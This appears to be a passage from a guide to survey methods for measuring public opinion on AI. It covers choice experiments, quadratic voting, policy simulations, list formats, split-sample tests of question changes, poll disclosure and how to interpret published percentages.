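In a *choice experiment*, people see two packages that differ in several features and say which they prefer. Researchers vary the features at random so that they can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. A proposal could favour innovation or safety, rely on governments or companies, and apply nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and also rated both.

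Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gap between governments and companies or between national and international rules. In the ratings, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint, so ratings alone could have supported a headline that people wanted regulation to promote innovation, even though they more often picked safety when they had to choose.

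But the 12-point gap could arise even if only a minority of people put safety first. Since people always chose one of the two proposals, the gap means that they chose about 56% of safety proposals and 44% of innovation proposals. If the researchers assigned these goals independently and equally often, both proposals had the same goal in half the pairs, and safety won about 62% of the time in the other half. That could happen if 24% of people always chose safety and the other 76% ignored the goal.

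The proposals also didn't say how much innovation people would lose by choosing safety. A person might accept a new chatbot arriving six months late but not a cancer treatment arriving ten years late.

Choice experiments can also measure whether an issue would change anyone's vote. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan did this for 34 British issues in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (2020). They asked people for their own positions, then had them choose between fictional candidates with different combinations of positions. An issue counted as important if changing a candidate's position on it tended to change people's choices. By this measure, the death penalty mattered a good deal to voters even though British politicians weren't debating it. AI could be similar, since few people name it as a top issue. An experiment with candidates who differ on AI and on the cost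 of living would test that better than asking people how important AI is to their vote.

Most choice experiments on AI seem to concern health care. In a Singapore study, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, who was responsible for decisions accounted for 31.5% of the "relative importance" of a hospital AI system's features, and whether the system could explain itself accounted for 27.7%. Researchers usually calculate such figures as follows:

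relative importance = difference between a feature's best and worst versions / sum of these differences for all features

The percentages therefore depend on which other features the researchers included, as with a capped list, and on how bad the worst version of each feature was. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of such experiments, counted 163 features across them, so 30% in one study isn't comparable with 30% in another.

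These experiments take effort to design and answer. *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* reports that one on clinical AI needed five versions of the questionnaire. Lundgren and Tallberg used only three features because people can consider only a few at once. Researchers can also use best-worst scaling first to choose which features to include. *Using Best–Worst Scaling Survey to Investigate the Relative Importance of Attributes* cut 13 features of hospital appointments to eight this way before a planned choice experiment.

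### Prices and votes

A question that states a specific trade-off is simpler than a choice experiment. A pollster could ask whether people support safety tests for medical AI if the tests delay new products by six months, and ask other randomly assigned groups about a delay of one year or three years. If support fell from 80% to 45% as the delay grew, a legislator would know roughly what length of delay might make a bill unpopular. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards that slow development can't show this, because people had to imagine the length of the delay themselves. People may still accept a delay more readily in a hypothetical question than when they are waiting for treatment.

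*Quadratic voting* gives people a budget of credits to spend on votes for several items. Casting n votes for an item costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. A person with 25 credits could buy five votes for one AI risk, or four for one risk and three for another.

The rising price gives people a reason to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. If a person already has *v* votes on an item, the next one costs 2*v* + 1 credits. She gets the most from her budget when an extra credit is worth about the same to her wherever she spends it:

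concern about job loss / votes for job loss = concern about privacy / votes for privacy

If she cares twice as much about job loss, she should give it twice as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, she would do best to put them all on job loss.

This reasoning assumes that people understand how many credits each vote takes and want to influence a result. In an ordinary poll their votes decide nothing, so they may spread the credits evenly or use them carelessly. Sawtooth Software's *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* reports that many respondents struggle even with the simpler task of dividing 100 points among items, particularly when there are more than about ten. Everyone also gets the same number of credits, so the votes can't show that one person is more worried about AI overall than another. Quadratic voting may work better for a small group that is setting priorities than for a national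 poll on AI.

### Showing people the arguments

A *policy simulation* gives people background information and arguments on both sides before asking for their view. The University of Maryland ran one with 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025 for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. One proposal in the simulation would require new AI programs to pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. People read five arguments for the proposal and five against, and said how convincing each was.

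Afterwards, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. The survey also asked how acceptable it was on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Seventy percent answered above 5 and 15% answered exactly 5. If everyone above 5 favoured the proposal and everyone below 5 opposed it, 9 of the 79 percentage points of support came from people who found it just tolerable. Among independents, 63% were in favour, but only 52% answered above 5. The scale therefore helps a legislator judge how much of the support is firm.

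Many people also found arguments on both sides convincing, an ambivalence that an ordinary yes-or-no question would not have shown. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing. For the first pair of arguments, the figures were 83% and 60%, so at least 43% of people must have found both convincing.

The choice of arguments can influence the result. One supporting argument described thousands of people whom an AI program had wrongly accused of fraud, some of whom lost their homes. The opposing arguments were more general and included no comparably vivid example, such as a patient who died waiting for an AI tool to pass its tests. The survey asked people's opinion of this proposal only after showing them the arguments, so it can't show how much the arguments changed their minds. Comparing their answers with those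 of a randomly chosen group that hadn't seen the arguments would measure that effect.

The simulation took about 20 minutes, and its participants came from opt-in panels, with a response rate of 7.9%. People willing to read that much about AI may not be typical of voters. The results are better evidence of what voters might think after a debate than of what they think now.

### When a short list is good enough

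The better designs need more answers, as this example with 13 AI concerns shows:

| Design | Answers needed from each person |
|---|---|
| Check-all list | One screen, with as many ticks as apply |
| Capped list | One screen, with up to three ticks |
| Item-by-item questions | 13 |
| Two-step design | 13 and a ranking |
| Best-worst scaling, 13 sets of four | 26 |
| Choosing between every possible pair | 78 |

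Best-worst scaling needs far fewer screens than comparing every pair when lists are long. For 50 items, *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* gives totals of 50 screens for best-worst scaling and 1,225 for all the pairs. But even 13 screens are a lot for a poll with room for only a few questions about AI.

Most people prefer check-all lists, which are also shorter. If those who abandon a longer poll are the least interested in AI, the remaining sample will look more concerned than the public is. A shorter question also leaves room for other questions, which may be more useful than measuring the same worries better.

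A check-all list is adequate for showing which worries are common and which are rare, because asking about each item separately usually produces much the same ranking. It is a poor way to measure how many people have a worry, or to compare two worries that are a few points apart. Pollsters who use one should shuffle the items, add "none of these", and report that people "selected" a risk, not that they "worry about" it.

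A capped list makes sense when the decision has a similar limit, such as choosing promises for a party leaflet that has room for only three. People who use polls also often care more about respondents' main worries than about the complete set, and a check-all list can't separate the main worries from the minor ones.

### Changing the format without losing the trend

Pollsters often keep a poor question because changing it would break a trend. After YouGov changed its question about issues in June 2025, a rise or fall between May and June could have come from the new format rather than a change in opinion. YouGov had also relabelled several issues, for example changing "The economy" to "Jobs and the economy".

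Researchers can test whether rewording a question changes the answers by running the old and new versions side by side in a split-sample experiment. Grace and colleagues did this with a slightly updated question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations among 1,329 researchers, so they combined the two groups. With a sample of that size, they could have missed a true difference of up to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

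The number of people needed depends on the gap that the pollster wants to detect. For shares near 50%, a useful approximation is:

people in each half = 39,200 / (gap in percentage points)²

This gives about 610 people in each half of the sample for an 8-point gap and about 1,570 for a 5-point gap. At those sizes, a survey has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the given size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. Weighting raises the number of people needed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for its survey of 1,330 adults. With that design effect, each half would need about 1,025 people for an 8-point gap and about 2,640 for a 5-point gap.

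Testing whether the new format affects men and women differently takes a much larger sample. To detect an 8-point difference between the format's effects on two groups of equal size, a pollster needs about four times as many people in total, or roughly 4,900 before allowing for weighting.

Suppose the overlap survey finds 40% on the old check-all list and 50% with separate questions. An earlier survey found 30% on the list. There are several ways to estimate what separate questions would have found then:

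| Assumed cause of the gap | Estimate for the earlier survey |
|---|---|
| The format always adds 10 points | 40% |
| Worried people miss 20% of boxes on the list | 37.5% |
| A sixth of unworried people say yes automatically | 41.7% |

The rise since the earlier survey is therefore between 8 and 12.5 points, even before allowing for chance. With 610 people per half, chance alone could shift the estimated 10-point gap by more than 5 points in either direction. Running both versions in two or three surveys would reduce this error and show whether the gap stays the same. Pollsters should publish the old figures unchanged and mark the break, so readers can see which numbers are estimates.

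The random halves also need similar dropout rates. If more people abandon the longer version, the groups are no longer comparable, and the pollster may mistake a difference in who finished for an effect of the format.

### What an AI poll should disclose

For every published percentage, readers need:

- the exact question, all the answers and any limit on how many people could choose
- the order of the items, or a note that it was random
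- the answers that the pollster combined, with the share who gave each one
- who was asked, as a share of the whole sample, and how many chose "not sure" or skipped the question
- the earlier questions and any information or arguments that people saw
- for open questions, the rules for sorting answers into categories
- the dates, the survey method, the source of the sample, the margin of error and the design effect
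- who paid for the poll, and which questions about AI the pollster hasn't published

These details are easy to provide. Puck's document includes the instructions for shuffling the 16 issues and for removing a respondent's first choice from the options in the second question. Annenberg's document lists the dates, sample size and design effect on its first page.

Researchers can also follow existing checklists. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a choice experiment with 3,000 people, used the American Association for Public Opinion Research's reporting guideline and a separate checklist for choice experiments. Its plans were registered ten days before the survey began. Registering plans in advance makes it harder to try several cutoffs and publish only the one that gives the most striking result.

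Pollsters should also say whether they tested the questions on ordinary people. In 38 of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, participants gave no feedback during the design stage. A few interviews about what people picture when they read "AI" can reveal misunderstandings that a larger sample would not, since a larger sample only makes the estimates more precise.

### How to read a figure

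A reader who knows the format can get a good idea of what a percentage means by taking these steps, shown here with the 47% of Americans who were "concerned" about AI in the spring 2026 survey by YouGov:

1. *Describe what people did.* They ticked "concerned" on a list of ten feelings, with no limit on the number of ticks.
2. *Check who is in the percentage.* It covers all 1,099 adult citizens in the survey. If only some had answered the question, the reader could multiply the result by their share of the sample.
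3. *Consider who could be missing or wrongly included.* Some people with a mild concern may have ticked only "cautious", and others may have missed the box. With item-by-item questions, the bigger risk is hesitant or automatic yeses. With a capped list, the reader should compare the result with the highest possible average. With a rating, the cutoff matters most.
4. *Look for a trend in the same format.* The share who ticked "concerned" hadn't changed since March 2025, but "skeptical" had fallen from 44% to 38%, slightly more than chance would usually produce.
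5. *Ask whether the conclusion would survive a different format.* "Most Americans aren't concerned about AI" would not, as Quinnipiac's much higher figure shows. "More Americans feel cautious than excited about AI" is much safer, because "cautious" led "excited" by 38 points on the same list.
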